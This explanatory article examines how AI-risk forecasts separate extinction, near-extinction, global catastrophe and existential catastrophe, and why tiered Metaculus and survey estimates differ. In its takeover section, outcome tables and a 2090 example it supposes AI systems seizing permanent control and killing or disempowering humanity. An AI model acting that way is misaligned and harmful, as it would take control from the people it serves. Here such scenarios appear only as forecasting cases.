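# How estimates of AI risk separate human extinction from mass death

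## What do catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe mean?

For years, philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters have estimated the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a disaster for humanity, in papers, surveys, forecasting tournaments and interviews. These estimates, which journalists often print side by side, are hard to compare because they can refer to different outcomes. One person who puts the risk at 10 percent may mean the chance that AI kills a tenth of the world's population, while another may mean the chance that AI systems end up in charge of the world with every human still alive. Researchers distinguish such outcomes with terms defined either by how many people die or by who controls the future.

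### Terms that count deaths

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a specified large share of humanity. Forecasters most often set the share at 10 percent within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. Other definitions include much smaller events. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, reports that the book's editors used a threshold of roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The forecasters' threshold requires about eighty times as many deaths, and a disaster could meet the editors' damage criterion while killing hardly anyone.

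Near-extinction means a fall of at least 95 percent in the human population. Such a fall could still leave about 400 million people alive, more than now live in the United States. Extinction means the death of every human, though in some forecast questions a population below 5,000 also counts as extinct.

Writers on AI often fail to distinguish human extinction from mass death. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "omnicide" for scenarios in which all or almost all humans die. They open with leading scientists' warnings about human extinction, then tell a series of stories to explain how it might happen. In one, a war between automated armies kills "almost all humans"; in another, a conflict between robotics companies and governments leaves most humans dead. Read strictly, these stories describe near-extinction or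 something less severe.

Every extinction is also a near-extinction, and every near-extinction is a global catastrophe. A consistent forecaster therefore cannot rate extinction as more likely than global catastrophe for the same cause and period. The exception is extinction through slow decline. If low birth rates shrank the population by 1 percent a year, it would lose about 5 percent in any five years, too little to count as a global catastrophe, and could dwindle this way for more than a thousand years. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately exclude this path. Forecasts that run to 2100 can ignore it too, because many of today's children would still be alive then even if all births stopped today.

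### Existential catastrophe

Counting deaths misses some outcomes that worry philosophers about as much as extinction does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 to cover them. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* reproduces his definition of it as a risk that would either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The first clause covers extinction, while the second is far wider and doesn't specify a number of deaths. An existential catastrophe occurs when such a risk comes about. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines existential risk more briefly as a threat to "the entire future of humanity".

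*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. Greaves gives several reasons not to define it simply as extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the concern can only be about premature extinction. Extinction through evolution into another species would not be a disaster in itself. The simpler definition also leaves out outcomes that seem comparably bad, such as a nuclear war or pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime that uses technology to rule the whole world permanently.

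The yardstick works only for people who think premature extinction is enormously bad, and Greaves acknowledges that ethicists dispute this. Permanence is also hard to judge. If a regime seized the world tomorrow, an observer a week later could not tell whether it would last forever or for thirty years, and so whether humanity had lost most of its future. Greaves therefore turns to definitions based on the loss of *expected* value, which an observer could at least estimate at the time.

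Forecasters need a definition whose terms a judge could in principle measure. A comment by Jhrosenberg on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, describes a study that counted either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse" as an existential catastrophe. Collapse meant at least a million years with a population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year. Under that definition, an AI takeover that left a few billion people alive in a rich economy would not be an existential catastrophe.

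American lawmakers chose a narrower meaning of "existential risk". The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, limits the term to the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. An earlier Senate text, published by the U.S. Congress, used one phrase, "global catastrophic and existential threats", for everything from significant harm to civilisation at the global scale up to extinction.

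The Act's usage is closer to ordinary English. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* points out that a war is "existential" for a country when it threatens to destroy the country, and that nobody uses the word for a war that only spoils its chances of growth. Another commenter replies that outcomes in which humanity fails to achieve its potential need a name, whether or not Bostrom picked a good one. Greaves partly sympathizes with the complaint about the word but keeps the broad sense for continuity with earlier work.

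### AI takeover and permanent disempowerment

An AI takeover happens when AI systems that do not share human aims gain effectively all power. Humans may or may not survive it. If they survive but lose control over their future for good, the result is permanent disempowerment.

An existential catastrophe need not look like a disaster to the people living through it. In the LessWrong post's example, AI systems leave humanity the Solar System and keep the rest of the 4 billion galaxies within reach. Everyone lives, perhaps in comfort, but the post still classes the outcome as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense because humanity has lost nearly everything it might have had. One commenter disagrees, arguing that Bostrom wrote of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which includes AI systems built by humans, so little potential would be wasted if they did something worthwhile with the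 galaxies. Greaves allows that AI systems without feelings could take over and humanity could die out without this being an existential catastrophe, if the AI systems went on to create large numbers of other beings with very good lives. Most people who worry about AI would surely still call that outcome a catastrophe, and it is an existential one on the ordinary reading, in which the potential at stake is humanity's.

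An AI takeover and mass death can happen together, but either can also happen without the other. A war can kill billions of people and leave the survivors in charge, and an AI can take over without killing anyone.

| Outcome | Global catastrophe | Extinction | AI takeover | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A war with automated weapons kills 2 billion people, and civilisation recovers | yes | no | no | no |
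| A group of people uses AI to kill everyone | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AI systems take power for good and spare everyone | no | no | yes | usually |
| AI systems take power and kill everyone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A human dictatorship uses AI to oppress the whole world for ever, without mass killing | no | no | no | yes |

The word "usually" reflects the dispute over the galaxies. It is a matter of judgement how much a surviving humanity must lose before the loss counts as drastic.

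### What people mean by "p(doom)"

In conversation, people blur most of these distinctions by using the term "p(doom)", where the p stands for probability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains the term as a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario. According to Axios, some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

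In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish extinction, near-extinction, a "loss of autonomy" in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a "loss of control" in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Their P(doom) includes only the first three. A world under AI government whose citizens work and marry as they please therefore counts as doom for some of the people Axios describes, but as survival for Cappelen and colleagues. They add that their arguments do not depend on this definition, though "the stricter the notion of doom, the lower its probability".

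The period also varies. Cappelen and colleagues have a few thousand years in mind, while the warnings that prompted the Axios article concerned the next decade. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who expect today's language models to stall but think later, more capable systems will be hard to control. Such a person could hold a high p(doom) for 2100 and a low one for 2030. A commenter under *Taboo P(doom)* notes that p(doom) can also mean either the probability that a bad outcome will happen or the probability that it is already inevitable, although speakers usually mean the first.

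These differences in definition make lists of famous people's estimates close to useless as comparisons. Axios puts Elon Musk's p(doom) of around 20 percent next to an estimate of 10 to 25 percent by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, but Amodei's figure is for "a catastrophic outcome", which could be much milder than extinction. Any ranking of the two men by pessimism may therefore reflect only how they define the outcome. One person may also give different numbers for different outcomes. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reports a podcast on which the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave roughly even odds of "doom" soon after human-level AI, and 10 to 20 percent for a takeover with many or most humans dead.

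According to the LessWrong post, a person can, without contradiction, put P(doom) at 20 percent and the probability of existential catastrophe at 90 to 98 percent, if they expect AI systems to take nearly everything but treat the survivors kindly. Readers disagreed about which term was stronger. One thought "doom" might cover the loss of a tenth of the population. Another wanted to reserve "x-risk", short for existential risk, for complete extinction and use "doom" for a bad future that people might survive to see.

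### The conditional extinction probability

Forecasters can avoid much of this by naming a severity threshold, which is the number or share of people an event must kill to count. A set of questions about the same cause at rising thresholds is called a tiered forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 2 percent chance of causing extinction by the same date. Since an extinction of this kind is also a catastrophe, the 2 percent lies inside the 10 percent, and division gives the chance of extinction *if* a catastrophe occurs:

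P(extinction | catastrophe) = P(extinction) ÷ P(catastrophe) = 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 0.20

This 20 percent is the conditional extinction probability, the chance the forecaster gives that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would kill everyone. The forecaster's estimate for extinction is therefore one fifth of the estimate for catastrophe.

The ratio measures how likely a catastrophe would be to end in extinction if one happened, but not how likely one is to happen. If the forecaster halved both estimates, to 5 percent and 1 percent, the conditional extinction probability would still be 20 percent, so a high ratio can go with a very low risk.

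Forecasters can also estimate a conditional probability directly, without the division. On Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, one question in the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) is whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95 percent or more. The answer is a conditional probability of *near-extinction*, so a consistent forecaster cannot put it lower than the conditional probability of extinction.

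Dividing an estimate of existential catastrophe by an estimate of global catastrophe doesn't work. Only the first includes AI takeovers that kill nobody, so the ratio could exceed 100 percent. Most published values of p(doom) have the same problem, which is a practical reason to leave them out of such calculations.

### Medians, experts and superforecasters

Published forecasts usually summarise the answers of a group. The median forecast is the middle answer when the answers are ranked by size, so a few people who answer 99 percent barely shift it. However, dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe can give a ratio that matches no forecaster's view. For example, one forecaster might put catastrophe at 10 percent and extinction at 5 percent, a second might say 20 and 1 percent, and a third 40 and 2 percent. The group medians are 20 and 2 percent, which suggests a 10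 percent chance of extinction if a catastrophe happens. The forecasters' own ratios are 50, 5 and 5 percent.

The groups are often domain experts or superforecasters. A domain expert works on the subject being forecast, such as an AI researcher who answers questions about AI. A superforecaster has a record of high accuracy on questions that are settled within months or a few years. Experts know more about the technology, but many of them have never had their predictions scored. Superforecasters have scored well on events very different from human extinction, and nobody can build up a track record on extinction itself.

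## Where do forecast questions draw the line, and why there?

Forecasters have set severity thresholds anywhere from a million deaths to the death of everyone. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked people at an Oxford conference how likely each of eight causes was to kill at least 1 million people, at least 1 billion people, or all of humanity before 2100. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, had two thresholds. The lower one, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI questions with the institute, was the death of more than 10 percent of humans within five years. The upper one was human extinction or a population below 5,000. The Metaculus series has a tier between those two called near-extinction, defined as a population fall of at least 10 percent within five years and at least 95 percent within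 25 years.

These thresholds are easier to compare as headcounts. About 8.2 billion people are alive now, according to UN figures reported by Pew Research Center.

| Threshold | Share of humanity dead | People left alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million dead | 0.012% | 8.199 billion |
| 10 million dead | 0.12% | 8.19 billion |
| 10% dead | 10% | 7.38 billion |
| 1 billion dead | 12.2% | 7.2 billion |
| 95% dead | 95% | 410 million |
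| 99.99% dead (for comparison only) | 99.99% | 820,000 |
| Fewer than 5,000 alive | more than 99.99994% | under 5,000 |
| Nobody alive | 100% | 0 |

The number of survivors falls by a much larger factor between 95 and 99.99994 percent dead than between 10 and 95 percent, even though the gap in percentage points is much smaller. Going from 7.38 billion people to 410 million divides the population by 18, while going from 410 million to 5,000 divides it by 82,000. If a series of disasters each killed half of the people still alive, about four would take the world from the 10 percent threshold to the 95 percent threshold, and about sixteen more would reduce the population to 5,000.

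The first step still involves far more deaths, almost 7 billion against 410 million. But a forecaster has to judge how hard an outcome is to bring about, and the ratio is a better guide to that because famines, diseases and wars tend to kill a proportion of the people they reach. It is only a rough guide, since a disease may run out of hosts as people become scarce, while an attacker who hunts survivors may not slow down in the same way.

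### Which past disasters would count?

A low threshold lets forecasters calculate a base rate from history. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, used a threshold of a million deaths when estimating the chance of events that might come before an existential catastrophe. Its forecasters found four pandemics in the past hundred years that met it: COVID, HIV/AIDS, the Hong Kong flu and the influenza of 1957–58. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 1 − (1 − 0.04)¹⁰, or about 34 percent. The Rwandan genocide of 1994, with about 800,000 dead, falls just below the threshold.

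The higher threshold of 10 million deaths, which the Future of Humanity Institute also used, excludes an earthquake that kills 10,000 people. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) note in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, that several past events meet this threshold, including the pandemic of 1918–20 and a number of wars and famines. Cancer, which kills about 10 million people every year, and heart and circulatory disease, which kills more than 20 million, also meet it on numbers alone. Forecast questions aren't meant to count these diseases, so the threshold must have an unwritten condition that the event be new and fairly sudden. Willis and colleagues are uneasy about that condition because it seems to exclude slow harms such as climate change, which they include in their own assessment.

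Recorded history has no clear example of an event that killed 10 percent of humanity within five years. The 1918 pandemic killed between 1 and 5.4 percent of the world's population, according to figures in *STAT 165 Final Project* (Bobick and Mackin, 2024), a student forecasting exercise. The blog Astral Codex Ten considers two stronger candidates, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. Each killed about 20 percent of humanity, but over a few decades. If the deaths had been spread evenly over twenty years, about 5 percent of humanity would have died in any five-year period. Either event would meet the threshold only if at least half of its deaths fell within a single five-year period, and the records don't show whether they did.

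*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* combines Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters to estimate how often mass-death events occur. It finds 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1 percent of humanity in under a decade, or about two per century. Above that threshold, a disaster ten times as deadly is about a tenth as common. That implies about one event killing at least 10 percent of humanity every five centuries, or about a 5 percent chance of one in any 25 years. These rates come from a curve fitted to all the events above 1 percent, and the records are patchy for earlier centuries.

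The curve is not useful for estimating the risk of extinction. If frequency depends only on the share of people killed, a 100 percent loss is almost as common as a 95 percent loss, because the two shares are so close. Nearly every near-extinction would then end in extinction, even though the population would still have to fall by a factor of tens of thousands. The historical record contains perhaps one near-extinction, the prehistoric Toba catastrophe, which may have been a supervolcano eruption. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists it with a 97 percent fall in the human population.

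The argument for a 10 percent threshold is that it singles out disasters worse than almost anything on record. But forecasters then have almost no past cases to count, so they must argue from models and analogies.

### Why 95 percent, and why 5,000?

A 95 percent loss today would leave about 400 million people, roughly the world's population in the middle of the fifteenth century, when humans were in no danger of dying out. The Metaculus tier therefore can't be based on the idea that the survivors would be too few to recover. More plausibly, it marks a disaster that has overwhelmed civilisation almost everywhere but left enough people to establish what happened. Metaculus asks separately whether humans would die out within 20 years of falling below 400 million, and its 44 forecasters put the chance at 22 percent.

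The 5,000 line makes more sense biologically. A small population can die out after the original disaster, through inbreeding, a failed harvest or an epidemic that a larger one would survive. Conservation biologists call the smallest population with a good chance of lasting many generations the *minimum viable population*. Their estimates for animal species are often a few thousand, though they vary widely by species and method. On this reasoning, a forecaster who counts fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction is assuming that those survivors will eventually die out.

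A line drawn at 5,000 survivors may be too high or too low, depending on where they are. Five thousand people in one valley with seed, tools and books might do well, and much smaller groups have settled islands. Five thousand people scattered across the continents in bands of thirty would form more than 160 tiny, separate populations. Estimates of viability also usually assume that whatever killed everyone else has stopped, as a nuclear war would, but an AI system might still be active.

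For most forecasts, the difference between 5,000 survivors and none probably matters little, since few scenarios end with a stable population of 3,000. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) uses the same threshold without the word "extinction". The tournament's organisers did not use it consistently. In a survey after the tournament, they asked for the probability of "human extinction" if human-level AI arrived by 2070 but did not define extinction, so some people may have had 5,000 survivors in mind and others none.

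### Could anyone judge the answer?

A forecast question normally needs a judge who can say, on a fixed date, what happened. If 10 percent of people died, governments and statisticians could probably still produce a usable death toll. If only 5,000 people survived, nobody could take a census, and after extinction nobody would be left to judge the question. Bobick and Mackin, who tried to forecast when the Earth's population would fall to 400 million, noted that most sources of information would go out of date after a mass extinction, so they assumed that the population is directly observable. The million-year test for unrecoverable collapse that Jhrosenberg describes is clearly defined, but nobody could confirm the result in time to score a forecast.

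Prizes are also a problem because, as Astral Codex Ten observes, nobody collects one if the world ends, which might tempt forecasters to answer too low. If humanity survives, judges would still learn little about whose forecast was better. Suppose one person gives AI extinction a 3 percent chance by 2100 and another gives it 0.4 percent. The first has given survival a 97 percent chance and the second 99.6 percent, so survival would favour the second forecast by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

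For dates after 2030, the tournament used *reciprocal scoring* instead. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the organisers rewarded them for predicting the others' answers accurately. These predictions can be scored immediately, without waiting for the outcome. But a participant can predict the others' forecasts accurately even if those forecasts are all wrong. Hadshar reports evidence that people with high reciprocal scores also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but says it is unclear whether this holds over decades.

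Questions about less severe events with earlier dates offer a partial check on forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes plans to track outcomes that will be known by 2030, such as the number of declared international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. The results could show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction, but not whether those views are right.

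### Rules that change the answer

A fixed number of deaths becomes a smaller share of humanity as the population grows, so questions with similar thresholds can classify the same disaster differently. A billion people was about 15 percent of humanity when Sandberg and Bostrom ran their 2008 survey and is 12 percent now. The UN expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, when a billion would be 9.7 percent. A disaster that killed exactly a billion people that year would meet the survey's threshold but not the 10 percent one. Samotsvety dealt with this by also converting its threshold of a million deaths into a share, 0.0118 percent of the population expected in 2029, and looking for past years that exceeded it.

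Sandberg and Bostrom also counted deaths differently for different causes. For AI and war they asked about the total killed before 2100, but for pandemics they asked about the single biggest one, so their figures for AI and pandemics don't measure the same thing. Three pandemics that killed 400 million people each would not pass the billion mark, although three wars with the same death tolls would.

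Forecast questions can also measure population decline instead of deaths. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asks whether the population will fall by a tenth in any five-year period, so births offset deaths. The UN projects that the population will grow by an average of about 35 million a year until it peaks in 2084. Five years of average growth would offset nearly 180 million deaths, so an event that killed exactly 10 percent of people would reduce the population by only about 8 percent. After 2084 this difference almost disappears. However, Tamay's wording is looser in another respect, because two unrelated disasters in the same five years can together meet the threshold.

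The time window matters more for AI than for most causes. Willis and colleagues think AI's spread through critical infrastructure could cause harms that slowly build up until civilisation collapses, and a five-year window might miss that entirely. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) starts its window at the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. This separates how dangerous such AI is from how soon it arrives, but it leaves out any catastrophe that takes longer than five years.

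An end date can exclude later deaths from a catastrophe that is still under way. lbiii's question stops at 2100, even if the population is still falling fast. The Metaculus near-extinction question for "other risks" closes at the end of 2099 but doesn't resolve until the end of 2124, so a catastrophe that starts on the last day still gets the full 25 years the question allows.

Forecasters also need a rule for which deaths count as caused by AI. Suppose terrorists use an AI system to help them make a pathogen, and a billion people die. One forecaster would count the deaths under AI, another under engineered pandemics. Metaculus asks about an AI "failure-mode", and a system that did exactly what the terrorists wanted has arguably not failed. Willis and colleagues judge that AI amplifies the risks from nuclear war and pandemics, so a rule that counts only AI failures would leave out much of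 the harm AI does. If the rule also covers disasters that AI made worse, the same deaths can appear under two headings, and anyone who adds the headings together overstates the total. Causes are also hard to separate in past disasters. Famine had weakened many of the Black Death's victims before the disease reached them, and most deaths in the European colonisation of the Americas came from disease, not fighting.

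Finally, question writers have to decide who counts as human. Willis and colleagues describe views on which humanity would continue if people uploaded their minds to computers, lived permanently underground or on another planet, or lost their free will to a powerful manipulator. On other views, those outcomes would end humanity, because human life requires this planet, real choices or a body. Willis and colleagues therefore consider well-being and the stability of institutions as well as deaths.

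Bobick and Mackin try to set rules for who counts as human. People with pacemakers or artificial limbs count, but people who cannot live without an electronic brain implant do not. Permanent settlers on other planets don't count either, even while visiting Earth. The year they ask about could therefore be one in which billions of people had willingly emigrated. In their simulation, they classify the replacement of ordinary humans by people who depend on brain implants as an AI catastrophe.

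### One takeover under every definition

Suppose AI systems take control of the world in 2090, when about 10.3 billion people are alive. Within five years, 30 percent of them, about 3.1 billion people, are dead. The rest die off over the following decades, and the last human dies in 2150.

| Question | Does this future count? |
|---|---|
| At least 1 million, 10 million or 1 billion dead by 2100 | yes |
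| More than 10% dead within five years, before 2100 | yes |
| Population down 10% within five years and 95% within 25 | depends on the path |
| Fewer than 5,000 people alive before 2100 | no |
| Extinction within five years of the takeover | no |
| Extinction by 2100 | no |
| Extinction by 2200 | yes |
| AI takeover by 2100 | yes |

The near-extinction answer depends on how fast the 7.2 billion people alive in 2095 die. If the same *number* die each year, about 131 million, then 4.6 billion are still alive when the 25 years end in 2115, and the answer is no. If the same *proportion* of the survivors die each year, about a third, the population passes the 95 percent mark in 2101 and the answer is yes. On both paths at least hundreds of millions are still alive in 2100, so the 5,000 line makes no difference.

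This is an existential catastrophe "by 2100" if the permanent loss of control in 2090 counts as one, but not if only extinction counts, because that happens in 2150.

A forecaster certain of this future would have to answer 100 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0 percent for human extinction from AI by 2100. Dividing the second answer by the first gives a conditional extinction probability of zero, even though no human survives the AI takeover.

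## What did the tiered forecasts from 2008 to Metaculus show?

The 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom was informal, and asked participants at the Oxford conference only for their best guesses. The median answers for disasters before 2100 were:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
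| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

AI was the only cause whose median estimate was no lower for extinction than for a billion deaths. For nuclear war, the extinction median was a tenth of the billion-death median, and for natural pandemics it was a hundredth. AI ranked seventh of the eight causes by likelihood of killing a million people, but tied for first with nanotechnology weapons by likelihood of killing everyone.

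The wording probably explains some of this. The survey's AI question covered only deaths from *superintelligent* AI, meaning a system far more capable than any human. If a much weaker AI system crashed a power grid and two million people died, those deaths would not count, whereas even a small nuclear war would count under the nuclear war question. The AI question therefore left out most of the ways AI might kill millions of people without threatening everyone.

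### What equal medians can hide

Equal medians don't show that the participants thought any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. Suppose five people put the chance that AI kills at least a billion people at 2, 5, 5, 20 and 50 percent, and the chance that it causes extinction at 0.5, 1, 5, 10 and 25 percent, in the same order. Both medians are 5 percent, although four of the five people gave extinction a lower chance.

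Blank answers can make the medians even more misleading. Sandberg and Bostrom left blanks out of their calculations, and they warn that some may have meant "zero" rather than "no opinion". For example, five people might answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent for a billion deaths. If the two least worried leave the extinction question blank because they think extinction is impossible, and the other three answer 3, 5 and 10 percent, both medians are again 5 percent, even though all five consider extinction less likely than a billion deaths. With the blanks counted as zeros, the extinction median would be 3 percent.

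Sandberg and Bostrom also plotted the individual answers and told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They mention biases such as *unpacking bias*, the tendency to give a risk a higher total probability when someone lists its causes, and the availability heuristic, which leads people to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. Unpacking doesn't seem to have inflated the total here. Participants separately put the overall risk of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, while the listed causes combine to about 16 percent if they are independent and nuclear war counts as part of "all wars". The difference could come from dangers that participants added themselves, such as a totalitarian world government or an ecological crisis.

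A bigger problem is that people who travel to a conference on global catastrophes probably rate them as more likely than other researchers do. That might raise all the estimates without changing how much they fall from one threshold to the next, but it could also affect the estimates for AI more than those for other causes, because some participants worked on AI risk. The survey is therefore poor evidence about the size of the risk, though it is decent evidence that a group of interested people in 2008 thought AI was unusually likely to kill everyone if it killed a billion.

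### How the Metaculus series works

Tamay Besiroglu, who posts under his first name, launched the Ragnarök series on Metaculus in October 2018. It differs from the Oxford survey in that nobody has to give a probability for AI killing 95 percent of humanity. Forecasters instead answer three simpler questions, whose answers anyone can multiply:

P(AI near-extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause | catastrophe) × P(95% dead | AI catastrophe)

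In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30 percent, the chance that AI would be the cause at 37 percent, and the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95 percent of people at 68 percent. Multiplying the first two numbers gives an 11 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, and multiplying all three gives a 7.5 percent chance of near-extinction from AI.

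The multiplication is exact for one person with consistent beliefs but only approximate for a crowd, because different people answer each question and because people who think an AI catastrophe is likely may also expect it to be deadlier. Suppose one forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 20 percent chance and thinks 90 percent of such catastrophes would be near-extinctions, while another says 2 percent and 10 percent. Their estimates of near-extinction are 18 percent and 0.2 percent, which average 9.1 percent. Averaging their answers before multiplying gives 11 percent times 50 percent, or 5.5 percent.

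Forecasters also struggle to keep their answers consistent. At one point the community's answers for the seven possible causes of a catastrophe added up to 132 percent: 34 for AI, 30 for nuclear war, 27 for biotechnology, 21 for other risks, 11 for natural pandemics, 6 for climate change and 3 for nanotechnology. Each answer estimates the probability that a catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to that cause, so the total should be roughly 100 percent unless forecasters expect several catastrophes. Scaling the answers down to total 100 percent would reduce AI's share from 34 to 26 percent.

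### The summaries of 2022 and 2023

In *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, Tamay combined the answers into a chance of catastrophe and a chance of near-extinction for each cause. He gave more weight to forecasters with good track records, typically measured on hundreds of resolved questions, rather than using the plain community forecast. He later updated his figures, so there are three sets. In each cell of this table, the first number is the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and the second is the chance of near-extinction.

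| Cause | Early edition, undated | June 2022 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.99%, 1.88% | 3.06%, 1.56% | 6.16%, 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 4.18%, 0.29% | 1.87%, 0.06% | 2.86%, 0.06% |
| Bioengineering | 4.18%, 0.17% | 2.21%, 0.07% | 1.52%, 0.07% |

In the early edition, forecasters rated nuclear war and bioengineering as slightly more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but they already considered AI more than six times as likely as nuclear war to cause near-extinction. Their estimates for AI catastrophe and AI near-extinction both roughly doubled between June 2022 and September 2023. The near-extinction estimate stayed at about half the catastrophe estimate, so forecasters came to think an AI catastrophe was more likely but did not much change their view of how deadly it would be.

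The survey's threshold of a billion deaths was close enough to Metaculus's threshold for a catastrophe to allow a rough comparison. The Oxford participants gave nuclear war and engineered pandemics each a 10 percent chance of killing at least a billion people. In September 2023 the Metaculus forecasters gave nuclear war a 2.86 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and engineered pandemics a 1.52 percent chance. The two groups' estimates for AI were much closer, at 5 percent in Oxford and 6.16 percent on Metaculus.

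The totals published with the September 2023 figures are wrong. They put the chance of at least one catastrophe at about 17 percent and of at least one near-extinction at about 1.9 percent, assuming that the causes are independent. If they are, the total is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, where each p is the chance for one cause. Applying this formula to the September 2023 figures for all the causes in the summary, including the smaller ones left out above, gives about 12 percent for catastrophe and 3.7 percent for near-extinction.

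The published totals can't be right even if the risks aren't independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 12.7 percent, so the published total of 17 percent is too high. It also doesn't match the figures in any of the three editions. The total of 1.9 percent for near-extinction is too low, because AI alone contributes 3.39 percent. That total matches the June 2022 figures, so it was probably left over from the previous update.

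### How the 95 percent question moved

Since then the community forecast on the 95 percent question has fallen by more than half. The table shows plain medians, which aren't weighted by track record, so they aren't a continuation of Tamay's figures. The dates are approximate, most of them based on the news stories that Metaculus showed beside the questions and the rest on the number of forecasters. A dash marks a missing figure.

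| Date | Catastrophe by 2100 | AI is the cause, if one occurs | At least 95% dead, if AI is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | – | 35% | 65% |
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% |
| Late 2024 | – | – | 57% |
| Late 2024 or early 2025 | – | – | 45% |
| Mid-2025 | 35% | – | 25% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 28% | 22% |
| October 2025 | 35% | 27% | 30% |
| About June 2026 | – | 25% | 30% |

The latest forecast, from about June 2026, is 30 percent, based on 329 Metaculus forecasters. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the implied chance of an AI catastrophe fell only from 11 to 9.5 percent, while the implied chance of near-extinction from AI fell from 7.5 to 2.8 percent. Almost all of the drop in the near-extinction figure comes from lower forecasts on the 95 percent question.

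A change in who was answering is at least as likely to explain the drop as a discovery in those months, since it's hard to name one that made AI catastrophes look so much more survivable. The number of forecasters grew from 226 to 304, and their opinions were deeply split. When the median was 45 percent, a quarter of Metaculus forecasters put the chance that an AI catastrophe would cause near-extinction at 13 percent or lower, and another quarter put it at 86 percent or higher. A few newcomers can swing the median of such a group. If 51 people answer 90 percent and 49 answer 10 percent, the median is 90, but four more people who answer 10 percent bring it down to 10.

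The exact number therefore deserves little trust, whether it is 68 or 30. AI's position relative to most other causes has been steadier. In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe a 5 percent chance of killing 95 percent of people, and in late 2025 they gave a biological one 8 percent. AI's lowest figure, 22 percent, was more than twice as high as either. Nanotechnology is the exception, at 48 percent in late 2025, though forecasters gave it only a 2 percent chance of being the cause of a catastrophe. The Oxford participants also thought nanotechnology weapons fairly likely to kill everyone if they killed a billion people. Their median estimates were 5 percent for extinction and 10 percent for a billion deaths.

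### Why is the extinction forecast so much lower?

jzima (2017), in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, posed a simpler question to Metaculus forecasters. According to Aird (2020), who compiled a database of such estimates, the answer is yes only if there are no living humans on 1 January 2100. The median was 1 percent in July 2019 and again in October 2025, by which time about 1,800 people had answered. In between it has at times dropped to 0.3 or 0.5 percent.

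Readers have complained that this contradicts the Ragnarök series. In October 2024 the series implied a 7.5 percent chance of near-extinction from AI alone, while the extinction forecast for all causes together was about 1 percent. But near-extinction leaves survivors, so the missing step is the chance that they die out too. The answer to Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling* (2021) has been 29 percent at one time and, as noted earlier, 22 percent at another. Multiplying the near-extinction estimates by those two numbers gives a rough chance of extinction:

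| Estimate | Near-extinction | Extinction, at 22% | Extinction, at 29% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes, September 2023, weighted by track record | 3.7% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| AI only, October 2024, community | 7.5% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| AI only, October 2025, community | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

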